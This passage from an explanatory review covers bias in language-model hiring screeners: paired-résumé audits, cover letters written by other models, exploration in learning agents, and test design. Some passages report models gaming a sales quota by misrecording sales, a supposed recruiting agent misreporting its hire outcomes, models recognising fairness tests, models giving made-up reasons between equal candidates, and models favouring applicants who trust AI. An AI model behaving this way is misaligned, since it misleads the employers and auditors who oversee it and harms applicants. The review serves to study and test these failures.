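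The explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is correlational. Safety examples make up about 5% of Olmo 3's instruction data, and the researchers did not retrain a model with more examples about disability to see if the penalty disappeared. Olmo 3's data also can't explain the results for other model families, whose developers may have used a different mixture.

To gather the internal evidence, the researchers gave a model the same pair of applicants twice, changing one applicant's label the second time, for example from "non-disabled" to "disabled". At each layer, or stage of processing, they measured how much the change pushed the model towards choosing that applicant. They then compared the post-trained model with its pre-trained version.

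In Olmo 3 32B, post-training shifted the final layer towards Black candidates by 0.44, towards women by 0.27, and away from disabled candidates by 0.08. Only the direction and relative size of these values are informative, because they measure movement towards one answer or the other. All three values were near zero in the early layers, so the difference arises later in processing. But the final-layer value is almost the same thing as the model's answer, so it mostly describes the bias rather than explaining it.

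Disability lowered the odds of selection by about 11% for applicants without work experience, compared with about 7% for those with it. Skills appeared only in the descriptions of previous jobs, so an applicant with no jobs also had no visible skills. Economists have found that human employers also rely more on group membership when they know less about a person, and a disabled applicant seeking a first job would be especially exposed to this.

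Few applicants disclose a disability as explicitly as these résumés did. It is more likely to show in an employment gap, an award or a request for an adjustment. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which disability-related awards lowered GPT-4's ranking of an otherwise identical résumé, so the penalty doesn't depend entirely on an explicit label. However, that result comes from an older model, and none of these studies tested an employment gap caused by illness.

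### Why audits disagree

The studies tested different models, signalled traits in different ways and gave the models different tasks. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) uses experiments from a 2024 thesis to show how much the results can depend on what a model is asked.

In one study, seven older models assessed the same résumés under different names or pronouns. The models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men and generally rated women as better qualified, but most offered them lower pay. The salary estimates that Keita and colleagues collected also favoured men. Auditors could therefore report opposite biases in the same model, depending on whether they asked only about hiring or only about pay.

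The table compares the main designs.

| Study | How the model learned the trait | What the model had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | First name | Write an email accepting or rejecting the applicant | Hispanic men accepted least often in most settings |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | First name or pronouns | Rate, hire and set pay | Women hired more often but usually offered less |
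| Gao and colleagues | Full name | Answer "yes" or "no" | Most newer models favoured Black names and women |
| Wang and colleagues | Explicit statement | Choose one of two applicants | Women and Black candidates favoured, disabled candidates penalised |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | First name | Score out of 10 | No average effect for developers, a penalty for female web writers |

A model can respond differently to two signals of the same trait. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues of more than 14.8 million prompts, which found that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The size and direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. A name also suggests class and nationality, while an explicit statement of group membership may prompt the model to apply what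 it learned about fairness in post-training.

The job and its description also affect a model's evaluations. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites research in which ChatGPT's evaluations reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements. The Bocconi researchers found that women scored lower in male-dominated occupations, but Wang and colleagues found no clear link between the advantage for women and the proportion of women in an occupation.

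Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, held more of these choices constant. They sent five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four cases. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero.

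The order of the list had at least as much influence as race. In the rankings, the first candidate listed gained about a tenth of a place, roughly twice the largest racial difference, but the study was too small to establish that the two effects differed in size.

The models also seemed to recognise the classic form of the test. When four applications differed only in the applicants' names, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on a disguised version in which the applicants also differed in quality. Only 2% of the models' unprompted explanations then mentioned a test of fairness or bias.

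This imitates real screening better than four copies of one résumé do, and it suggests that racial bias triggered by names alone may now be small in some leading models. But the researchers used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision, and names were the only signal. The result doesn't rule out bias over disability, dialect or the way an applicant describes their work.

### What a one-word answer leaves out

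Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The model then always gives its most probable answer. This makes a test easy to repeat but loses information about how close the decision was.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% for a résumé under one name and 55% under another. At temperature zero, both applicants get a "yes", and the test records no difference. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, the test records opposite decisions. The measured gap depends on how many applicants fall near 50%, which changes with the job and the quality of the résumés. If a screener ranked applicants by these probabilities, the difference between 95% and 55% could change an applicant's rank by hundreds of places.

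One-word answers also prevent the model from writing out its reasoning, and the researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the models that have it. Employers may well leave it on. In the tests by Gerszberg and colleagues, asking for a reason made models 15% to 40% less likely to hire, without reliably reducing the bias. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated part of their experiment with reasoning turned on in two models, and the small racial difference in ratings shrank. The effect of reasoning probably varies by model, so an employer learns little from an audit that used a different setting. An audit that uses a short prompt can also miss bias that appears when the prompt includes realistic details about the company.

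### Signals inside the model

A model might make equal decisions but still associate competence with certain groups. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) looked for such associations in three small, older models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families.

The researchers first recorded the models' internal activity on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and on others written by a supposed beginner. The average difference in activity between the two sets gave them a direction inside each model that represents expertise. They could then give any prompt an expertise score by measuring how far it moved the model in that direction.

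The researchers tested whether the direction affects decisions by changing Gemma 2 2B's activity while it judged applicants for an IT job. The model normally hired about 50% of them. Adding the direction to its activity raised that share to 75%, and subtracting the direction lowered it to 25%.

In a separate task, users asked career questions and mentioned their race, sex or income. The expertise score differed between groups even where the complexity of the model's answers did not. The groups with high scores varied between models. Gemma 2 2B gave white and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while the larger Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users.

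The evidence for hiring is weaker. The researchers submitted 111 résumés under names that signalled different combinations of race and sex, and found no significant differences in hiring rates. The main text says the internal signals nevertheless differed between groups, but the appendix reports no significant difference in those either. The study therefore shows that equal answers can conceal unequal internal signals when a model gives career advice, but does not establish that this happens when a model screens applicants.

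### Bias towards applications written by certain models

Language models can show a bias that involves no protected trait when they judge applications written by other language models. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested whether an applicant's chances depend on which model wrote the cover letter.

The study covered ten jobs, from primary school teacher to chief financial officer, with 50 real, anonymised CVs for each. Half the candidates were a strong fit for the job and half were a moderate fit. Eleven models each wrote a letter for every candidate, producing 5,500 letters. Nine were commercial models that run on a provider's servers, and two were small models that people can run free on a laptop. The nine commercial models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone, or both, for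 a total of 414,000 evaluations.

When the screeners saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and letters by the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 below. Adding the CV greatly reduced the differences, and the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. Letters by the two models that run on a laptop still scored lowest.

Some screeners also favoured their own writing. With both documents available, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points and GPT-5 mini an extra 0.19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no such preference. Earlier work by Xu and colleagues, cited by Pagan and colleagues, found that models preferred résumés they had generated to human-written ones 67% to 82% of the time.

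The preferences mostly came from the style of the letters. Staying close to the job advertisement raised a letter's score the most, and being easier to read also raised it. About twenty such measurable features explained nearly as much of the remaining variation in scores as the writer's identity did. A letter can echo the advertisement without adding any information about the applicant, so a screener that rewards this closeness has much the same weakness as a keyword filter.

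To estimate the effect on a shortlist, the researchers ranked the 50 candidates for each job by CV, then gave the top 25 letters from one model and the bottom 25 letters from another. Even when everyone used the same model, about two of the top 25 lost their places, because scores near the cut-off are close together. In the worst combination, with Llama 3.1 8B writing for the stronger candidates and DeepSeek V3.2 for the weaker ones, a further 1.8 lost their places on average. With some screeners, the additional loss reached 3.2.

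This is a worst case, since real applicants would not divide so neatly between a bad tool and a good one, but the damage to the people affected is serious. If the office manager from the earlier example wrote her letter with a small free model, she could lose an interview to someone less qualified who used a better one. She would have no way of finding out why, and the employer wouldn't know either, because it can't see which tool each applicant used. Comparing selection rates by race or sex might not reveal the problem.

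Pagan and colleagues argue that the burden falls mainly on poorer applicants, who can't pay for a commercial model. The experiment only partly supports this. Many people who pay nothing use the free version of a commercial chatbot instead of running a model on a laptop, and some of the commercial models in the test also wrote letters that scored below average. The laptop models were also much smaller, so their poor results may reflect their size more than where they run. Work by Xu and colleagues suggests that applicants who write their own letters could face a larger disadvantage, but this experiment included no letters written by people.

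## Letting the agent learn from its own hires

A language model that judges every application from scratch can repeat the same biases from one vacancy to the next. An agent that records how its hires perform can use those results to adjust its judgement. This may correct a mistaken preference, but it can also create a new one, because the agent sees results only for the people it chose.

Such an agent has to balance exploitation (repeating what has worked) against exploration (choosing an uncertain option partly to learn how good it is). Exploration is riskier than exploitation for the current hire, but what the agent learns may improve later hires.

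### How one failure can exclude a group

Suppose an agent repeatedly fills the same job from two groups, A and B, and 60% of hires from each group succeed. The agent isn't given this rate, so it estimates each group's success rate as (successes + 1) / (hires + 2). After hiring one person from each group, it always hires from the group with the higher estimate.

If the first hire from A succeeds and the first from B fails, the estimates are 67% and 33%. The agent will return to B only if A's estimate drops below 33%, which would take four failures in a row immediately, or a similarly bad run later. The chance of this ever happening is about 4%. Otherwise the agent never hires from B again, and its estimate for B stays at 33%, based on one hire.

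The first two hires have a 48% chance of producing one success and one failure. In about 46% of companies using this agent, a single early failure would therefore permanently exclude one group, chosen by chance. Because the two groups are equally good, the employer would lose nothing and would see no reason in its results to investigate. If 80% of hires from B would succeed, the agent would still have an 11% chance of abandoning B after one failure. The employer would then make one fewer successful hire in every five.

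### Stereotypes without a real difference

The agent in this example never explores, but a much better rule can also produce false beliefs. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) showed this in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* using Thompson sampling, a standard method that performs optimally over a long enough run. The program keeps a range of plausible success rates for each group, draws one value at random from each range, and chooses the group with the highest draw. A group with a short record has a wide range, so it still gets some chances.

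Every group starts with an expected success rate of 0.5. One successful hire raises a group's rate to 0.67 and a second raises it to 0.75, while groups the program hasn't hired from stay at 0.5. The program therefore begins to favor the first group it chose, even though no hire from the other groups has failed.

Bai and colleagues ran 50 simulated games, each with 40 choices among four groups, in which every choice had a 90% chance of success. The program came to choose one group most of the time and rated it above the rest. When the researchers gave the groups different success rates, from 10% to 90%, the same program found the best group and estimated most of the rates accurately. The program misjudges the groups when the first one it settles on is already good, because it then has little to gain by learning about the others.

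The researchers found the same pattern in two online experiments with 2,404 people. Participants chose helpers from four invented groups for a small business in a fictional city, and earned a cent each time a helper made the business grow. Chance and a sensible search for reward are therefore enough to create a stereotype, but the experiments don't show that most stereotypes begin this way.

### Four invented groups and 40 jobs

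In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a hiring version of this game. The model acts as a consultant to the mayor of Toma City. In each of 40 rounds, it fills one vacancy from four applicants, one each from the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and knows only which group each applicant belongs to. It learns immediately whether the hire succeeded, and each success earns a point. Its instructions are to make as many good hires as possible. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

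The 20 jobs fall into four types according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both and janitors low on both, while lawyers rank high only on competence and childcare aides only on warmth. During the game, the model learns only from the growing record of its choices and their results in the conversation, without further training.

The stratification index measures how far the groups are sorted into different types of job. For each group, let pⱼ be the share of its hires that went to job type j. The entropy of these shares, −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ, is 2 if the group's hires are spread evenly over the four types and 0 if they are all in one. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the four groups, averaged over all games. It runs from 0, when every group is spread evenly, to 2, when each group works in only one type of job.

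| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each answer | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because a group gets only about ten jobs in a game, and ten jobs rarely divide evenly among four types. Suppose each group has one main type of job and its remaining hires are split evenly among the other three. The human score then corresponds to about 76% of a group's hires in its main type, the models' average to 90%, and o3's score to 98%.

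The models might have associated the invented names with certain jobs from the start. Wu and colleagues checked this in two ways. They measured how much a group's jobs differed from one game to the next, and found about as much variation as among people. They also asked models to fill single vacancies without feedback, 400 times for each model and prompt type. The index for these choices ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. The researchers compare this with the random baseline of 0.25, but that baseline applies to games of 40 hires. Over 400 choices, chance would give only about 0.02, so some models probably did begin with weak associations. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 when it answered directly, and its assignments in the full game also varied less than the other models'. Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost no initial preference and still sorted the groups strongly, so the main finding holds.

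Newer and larger models sorted people more than older or smaller ones in every model family the researchers compared. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Models that did better on BBQ, a benchmark for stereotypes in answers to single questions, did worse in the game. The researchers suggest that stronger models draw sharper conclusions from past results, whereas a weaker model that chooses almost at random never builds a pattern. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. The newest models in the experiment date from 2025.

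### What reduced the sorting

The table shows the main remedies that Wu and colleagues tried. They tested the extra personal details in another version of the game, where the model resettles refugees in Canadian cities.

| Change | Effect on the index |
|---|---|
| Reasoning before each answer | Mostly small reductions, often within the range of chance |
| More random word choice (a temperature of 1.5) | No significant change in three of four models |
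| Asking the model to be fair, or describing fairness as its own value or diversity as the city's | Some reductions, but inconsistent |
| Giving each person's age and education | Average reduction of 0.70 |
| Giving each person's hair colour and tattoo shape | Average reduction of 0.42 |
| Adding a bonus for diversity to the objective | Below 0.25 for almost every model, though Gemini stayed high |

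The diversity bonus for each hire was 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of people the model had already hired from the same group for that type of job. The first Tufa hired for a medical or teaching job earned an extra point, the second half a point, and the third a third of a point.

The bonus is a large incentive. With ten vacancies of each type, a model that always hired one group for each type would collect about 12 bonus points over the game, compared with about 27 for one that spread its hires as evenly as possible. Both strategies would earn an expected 36 points from successful hires. The bonus worked because it raised the score for varied hiring, while a request to be fair left the score unchanged. The model could also calculate the bonus, which probably made it more effective than the request.

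In another version of the game, the groups really did differ, each being suited to one type of job, and the bonus lowered the number of successful hires by penalising correct choices. An employer would have to know whether its groups of applicants differ to tell whether the bonus was appropriate, but that difference is what the agent is trying to learn about. The employer would also be rewarding the agent for choosing people by group, which creates legal difficulties when the groups are races or sexes.

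### How closely the game resembles hiring

Exploration can gain little in the game because, at a 90% success rate, even a perfect group would improve on the first one by only ten percentage points. When Wu and colleagues lowered the rate to 10%, the models explored more and sorted people less. Llama 4 Maverick's index fell to 0.31 when it reasoned before each answer, but was 1.23 when it answered directly. Only GPT-4o without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored below the random baseline.

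The researchers then asked GPT-4o what percentage of the population could succeed in each job and used its answers, which ranged from 6% to 87%, as more realistic success rates. With these rates, GPT-4o's index rose again to 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it. But the share of all people who could become doctors differs from the share of qualified applicants who would do well. The right rate also depends on what the employer counts as success. At the firm in *Hiring as Exploration*, only about 10% of the applicants whom recruiters selected for interview were eventually hired, so an agent that learned from interview results would have good reason to keep exploring. If the employer counted everyone who passed a probation period as a success, the rate could be close to the game's 90%.

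Feedback on job performance also comes much later in real life, but recruiters react to a shortlist within hours. An agent that learns from these reactions, as LinkedIn's does, could quickly settle on a narrow group of candidates, but it would be learning what the recruiter likes, which is a proxy objective. Wu and colleagues did not test this kind of feedback.

Applicants in the main game had no qualifications, so the model could explain a success or failure only by group membership. The refugee version suggests that real résumés would weaken the effect, since age and education reduced sorting more than tattoos did. But Gemini and Claude kept an index of around 0.7 even with the extra information. Résumés seldom name the applicant's group, but an agent could form the same kind of false belief about a college or a previous employer, and either can be a proxy feature for race.

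With real groups, older stereotypes may matter more than new ones. The researchers repeated the game with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and with jobs stereotypically associated with each, such as surgeon, janitor, landscaper and programmer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had indexes between 1.21 and 1.52, but they assigned the groups to similar jobs in every game, mostly repeating associations from their training.

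Wu and colleagues also tested whether models notice real differences between groups. They gave each group a 90% success rate in one type of job and 75%, 80% or 85% in the others, then asked which group was best at a given job. Models were right 26.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and did no better after 80 rounds. The researchers attribute this to poor exploration. But 40 hires across four groups and four job types average only 2.5 per combination, and reliably distinguishing 90% from 85% takes nearly 700 hires from each group. Even a model that explored perfectly would have failed most of the time. The models' mistake was to answer confidently. If an employer hires a few dozen people a year, its agent's conclusions about groups will probably be mostly noise.

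The game is good evidence that language models generalise too quickly from a few outcomes, but a poor guide to the size of the effect in recruitment. It also measures only how groups divide between types of job. An agent that filled only one type of job could not assign a group it had judged unsuitable to another, so the same tendency would exclude people completely.

### Agents that share their experience

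A company that sells a recruiting agent might pool all its customers' results so that each one learns faster. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, tested the effect of pooling in networks of ten hiring managers who chose among ten groups. In some networks all the managers saw one another's results, and in others each manager learned alone.

When one group was better than the others, sharing helped. Networks of managers that used Thompson sampling earned 2.1% more and found the best group about 170 rounds sooner. When all groups were equal, sharing brought no benefit and concentrated the hires, with over half going to a few groups and less than 1% to some others. Without sharing, each group got about 10%.

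The concentration was stronger when GPT-4o played the managers. With shared results, about 80% of hires went to a single group. The researchers summarized the results for GPT-4o, so its choices may partly reflect how they presented the information. But 2,000 human participants behaved similarly, and a later preprint, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, reports the same pattern among hiring professionals.

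Sharing has this effect because the managers no longer make their mistakes independently. Ten managers who learn separately will probably settle on different groups, so another can still hire an applicant whom one of them undervalues. If they share their results, an early run of luck for one group influences all ten. Starting with optimistic estimates for every group, or using a rule that explores more, reduced the concentration but did not eliminate it.

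### Rewarding uncertainty

An employer can also build exploration into the screener's scoring rule, without any bonus for a particular group. *Hiring as Exploration* tested this with records from a large American company that was recruiting for consulting, financial analysis and data science. The software decided whom to invite to a first interview, using an upper-confidence-bound rule:

1. Estimate each applicant's probability of being hired if interviewed.
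2. Estimate how uncertain that figure is. Uncertainty is high when the records contain few similar people.
3. Add a bonus for uncertainty to get an optimistic but plausible estimate.
4. Interview the applicants with the highest optimistic estimates.
5. Add their results to the records and update the model before the next round.

A simple version of the score is p + αs, where p is the estimated probability, s is its standard error and α is the weight the employer gives to exploration. Suppose α is 1. A conventional applicant with an estimate of 30% and a standard error of 2 points scores 32. An unusual applicant with an estimate of 25% and a standard error of 8 points scores 33 and gets the interview. Once the employer has interviewed enough similar people to reduce that error to 2 points, the bonus for uncertainty shrinks, and the next such applicant will score 27 unless the interview results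 have changed the estimate.

This rule would also have prevented the permanent exclusion in the example with groups A and B. Each hire from A makes A's estimate more certain, which shrinks its bonus, while B's bonus stays large. Unless A's results are far better, B's estimate plus bonus eventually exceeds A's, and the agent tries B again.

The researchers compared the rule with the company's recruiters and with a standard supervised model that also updated its records but did not raise candidates' scores when it was uncertain about them.

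| | Recruiters | Standard model | Uncertainty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of selected applicants who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black and Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |

With exploration, the software produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model, but still 17 more than the recruiters. The uncertainty bonus also raised the share of women and led to better candidates than a standard model with a quota for each group. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and sex from the software, it still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had. Hiding these traits mainly raised the share of Asian applicants and lowered the share of white applicants.

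Because these hire rates are partly inferred, the researchers separately checked them using the random assignment of applications to stricter or more lenient recruiters. Among applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, those with high exploration scores were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. By the same check, following the standard model would raise the hire rate but reduce the minority share.

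This is stronger evidence about real applicants than the Toma City game provides, but it is not a live trial. The software could learn only from candidates it selected whom the company had also interviewed, so it had no results for most of the unconventional candidates it would have picked. Its target was also whether a candidate was hired, rather than job performance. In a small group of employees with performance records, both models' scores correlated more strongly with ratings and promotions than did scores from a model that imitated the recruiters. That is encouraging, but these employees had already passed every stage of the hiring process.

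The rule doesn't always help disadvantaged groups. It favours people the records contain little information about, and at this company those people were often Black or Hispanic. If a group is common in the records and interviewers have consistently marked it down, the model's estimate for it will be low, with little uncertainty, and the group will get almost no bonus. Exploration can't correct this bias in the labels because it only makes up for missing data.

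Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested language models on exploration and exploitation separately. They found that reasoning models were the most promising at exploitation, though often too slow or expensive for practical use. Together with the Toma City results, this suggests using a language model to read applications and a separate statistical rule to decide how much to explore, rather than relying on the model for both.

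### When two agents discuss an applicant

An agent can also revise its judgement while it considers a single application. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) studies a procedure in which one agent represents the employer and another represents the applicant. The employer's agent sees only the job posting and asks about its requirements, while the applicant's agent sees only the résumé and answers with evidence from it. They usually exchange several messages before fixed rules turn their scores into a decision. The paper compares this procedure with a single request in which one model reads both documents and scores the match from both sides.

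The experiment used 200 job postings, each with one strong, one borderline and one weak constructed résumé. With GPT-5.5, the share of applications that advanced rose from 33.3% with a single request to 39.3% with two agents. With Claude Opus 4.7, it rose from 34.0% to 35.5%.

The two-agent procedure changed which applications advanced, not just how many. With GPT-5.5, it advanced 42 borderline applications that the single request had rejected, but rejected six strong ones that the single request had advanced. With Opus 4.7, it added 24 applications and removed 15. When the researchers lowered the single request's pass mark so that both procedures advanced similar numbers of borderline applications, their selections still differed. With GPT-5.5, 43 applications passed all three runs of the single request and 36 passed all three runs with two agents, but only 24 passed all six.

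Some of these selections also failed to recur. The researchers took the applications that had passed all three two-agent runs and ran the procedure three more times. Overall, 80% passed again, not much below the 85% for the single request's consistent selections. Most of the failures were among the applications that the single request had not consistently selected. Only 11 of those 20 passed every time, compared with 34 of the 36 that both methods had consistently selected.

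The applicants were fictional, so the experiment doesn't show which procedure finds better employees. It also can't show whether the conversation caused the difference, since the two procedures used different decision rules and the two-agent version first rejected applications with very few matching skills. The researchers did not compare demographic groups. The result still matters for an agent that learns from its hires, because if a borderline applicant gets through on one run and not on another, chance helps decide which experiences the agent learns from. An agent that explores too little can develop a lasting preference from these chance outcomes.

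### Gaming the target

The models in Toma City formed false beliefs while pursuing their target as intended. An agent can also game its target, as in the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, and the risk grows when it controls some of the records used to score it. A recruiting agent that had to report successful hires could count an early resignation as a success, or avoid vacancies that are hard to fill.

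The best available evidence comes from work other than hiring. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues designed a sales task in which models could reach their quota by recording a colleague's sale as their own or by accepting a sale with too large a discount. Grok 4 gamed its tasks most often and the Claude models least. Every model with adjustable reasoning effort gamed tasks more often at high effort than at low, although the difference was sometimes within the margin of error. Explicitly forbidding gaming, or letting the model report that it couldn't complete the task, reduced it substantially but didn't eliminate it.

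Nobody appears to have published a similar test with a recruiting agent. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work. The researchers rewrote the introductions of 566 real résumés to express different attitudes to AI, then had seven models choose between versions of the same résumé. Every model preferred applicants who trusted AI over those who stressed checking its work, by a net margin of 42 to 81 percentage points. This preference has nothing to do with merit in most jobs, but it isn't gaming, because the models gained no reward from it.

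A biased filter could still reinforce itself if the people an agent selects later decide how much authority the agent gets. Mao and colleagues simulated this with company boards made up of language models. Boards instructed to trust AI approved 86.5% of proposals that contained a fatal flaw, compared with 14.9% for sceptical boards. These figures measure the effect of instructions on simulated directors, and real managers hired this way might be more careful. To test for gaming directly, researchers could give a recruiting agent a quota and some control over how it records results, then compare its reports with what happened to the applicants.

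## Testing the screener before it is used

Before a screening agent handles real applications, its buyer or developer can test it on made-up ones. They can check whether it picks the better of two candidates, whether it treats equally good candidates alike, and whether it gives the same answer when given the same application twice. Paired-résumé tests cover only the second check, and their results are hard to interpret if the screener fails either of the others.

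### Picking the better candidate

Validity is the degree to which a screening decision follows job-relevant qualifications and ignores everything else. It is hard to measure because real applications seldom come with a right answer, and agreement with past recruiters only shows that the software copies them. Castleman and colleagues solved this by constructing pairs in which one candidate is better by design:

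1. They collected 186 job descriptions from Greenhouse and had language models list each job's required and preferred qualifications.
2. For each job, a model wrote a base résumé with exactly the required qualifications.
3. They removed one, two or three required qualifications to make a weaker candidate, or added as many preferred ones to make a stronger candidate.
4. To make equal pairs, they reworded a copy of the base résumé and gave the two versions different signals of race and sex. The signal was either a name or an explicit item, such as an award from a professional association for one group.

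The screener sees two résumés and may pick one or decline to choose. Criterion validity is the fraction of unequal pairs in which it picks the better candidate. Discriminant validity is the fraction of equal pairs in which it declines to choose. A perfect screener scores 1 on both.

The table gives results for seven of the nine models. The results are shown as ranges because they varied with whether Claude or Gemini had written the résumés. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

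| Model | Picked the better candidate, one qualification apart | Picked the better candidate, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

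Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average criterion validity of 0.96. Larger and newer models generally did better in the test, and all the models tested are now old, so current ones may well score higher. The method is more useful to an employer than the scores because it works with any job description, including the employer's own.

A screener can score low because it picks the weaker candidate or because it refuses to choose. When candidates were one qualification apart, Llama 3.3 70B scored no better than chance, but 94% of its errors were refusals, and it seldom picked the weaker candidate. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on those pairs, but about two thirds of its errors were choices of the weaker candidate. If a refusal sends both applications to a recruiter, most of the 70B model's errors take up the recruiter's time, while most of the 8B model's errors reject the stronger candidate.

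These pairs are also easier than most real choices. The better candidate has every qualification the other has, plus more, whereas a recruiter often has to weigh different strengths, such as the office manager's nine years of experience against another applicant's degree. The test has no right answer for such a pair. When Castleman and colleagues built pairs from real software engineers' résumés, posted anonymously on Reddit, criterion validity fell by an average of 0.09. A high score is therefore a minimum requirement, and an employer still has to decide how the screener should weigh different qualifications.

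### Treating equals alike

Across all the jobs, most models declined to choose in fewer than 90% of equal pairs that carried demographic information. They generally chose more often when the résumé stated the trait than when only a name suggested it. Some explanations described the candidates as equally qualified and then cited a difference that did not exist, such as "better formatting".

A screener that chooses arbitrarily is not necessarily biased against any group, since it may still pick each group equally often. When forced to choose, GPT-5 selected the groups at nearly equal rates, while several other models selected white men least often.

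The two kinds of validity have to be considered together, because a screener that always declined to choose would score 1 on equal pairs and 0 on unequal ones. Llama 3.3 70B tends toward this pattern.

### Equal rates and bad choices

A screener can select candidates from every group at the same rate and still choose badly. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, with 40 strong candidates in each group, and the software advances half of each group at random. The impact ratio is 1, but on average the software rejects 20 strong men and 20 strong women while advancing 60 weak candidates.

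Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight widely used AI platforms, first with matched résumés and then with résumés that didn't fit the job or had been stuffed with keywords. Several models that had looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant, a problem Webster calls the "Illusion of Neutrality".

A test can miss bias if the software approves nearly everyone. In an experiment in *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), most models shortlisted every applicant, so there was no disparity to measure. The same models might treat groups differently if they had to reject most of the pool.

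A bias test should include people the screener ought to reject. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure at the staffing company ManpowerGroup that does this. The procedure adds signals of sex, age, residence, language or disability to both suitable and unsuitable candidates, so it can detect whether a signal promotes an unqualified person or demotes a qualified one.

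Their demonstration used 100 base candidates and nine measures. Changes in score and shortlist membership stayed within tolerance for every signal, but a measure of rank movement and a measure of ranking quality gave borderline results. One of these results was for the neutral résumés, which had no demographic signal. An employer that checked only shortlists would have missed the borderline results.

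### How many pairs a test needs

The evidence in a paired-résumé test comes only from pairs in which the two applicants get different answers. If the name has no effect, these pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from even:

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

where b is the number of pairs in which only the first group's applicant advances and c is the number in which only the second group's does. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time.

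GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model in Gao and colleagues' study that significantly favoured white names. Of 24,024 pairs, it advanced only the white name in 953 and only the Black name in 443. The callback gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's statistic, with continuity correction, is 509² / 1,396, or about 186, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

An employer testing the same model on 500 pairs would expect about 29 pairs with different answers, about 10 more of them in one direction than in the other. The statistic would then be 10² / 29, or 3.4, which is below the threshold. Allowing for chance, a test of this size would detect the bias only about four times in ten. The employer would need about 1,100 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it.

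The number depends heavily on how often the screener answers differently within a pair. The table uses three rates from Gao's results and shows roughly what a test would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| Pairs with different answers | Model with that rate | Smallest gap that 500 pairs can detect | Pairs needed to detect a 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | Gemma 4 31B | 2 points | 2,000 |
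| 5.8% | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.2 points | 4,800 |
| 15.2% | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 points | 12,100 |

A 500-pair test would therefore probably miss a gap of 2.1 points, the size Kline and colleagues measured in human decisions, in all but the most consistent screeners. A vendor that reports "no significant bias" should also state the smallest gap its test could have found.

These figures assume that the pairs are independent. Five hundred pairs built from ten job postings may contain much less information than 500 from separate postings, because a quirk of one posting affects all its pairs. Gao's team used four pairs per posting and found that this dependence made almost no difference. Their confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points is what independent pairs would give.

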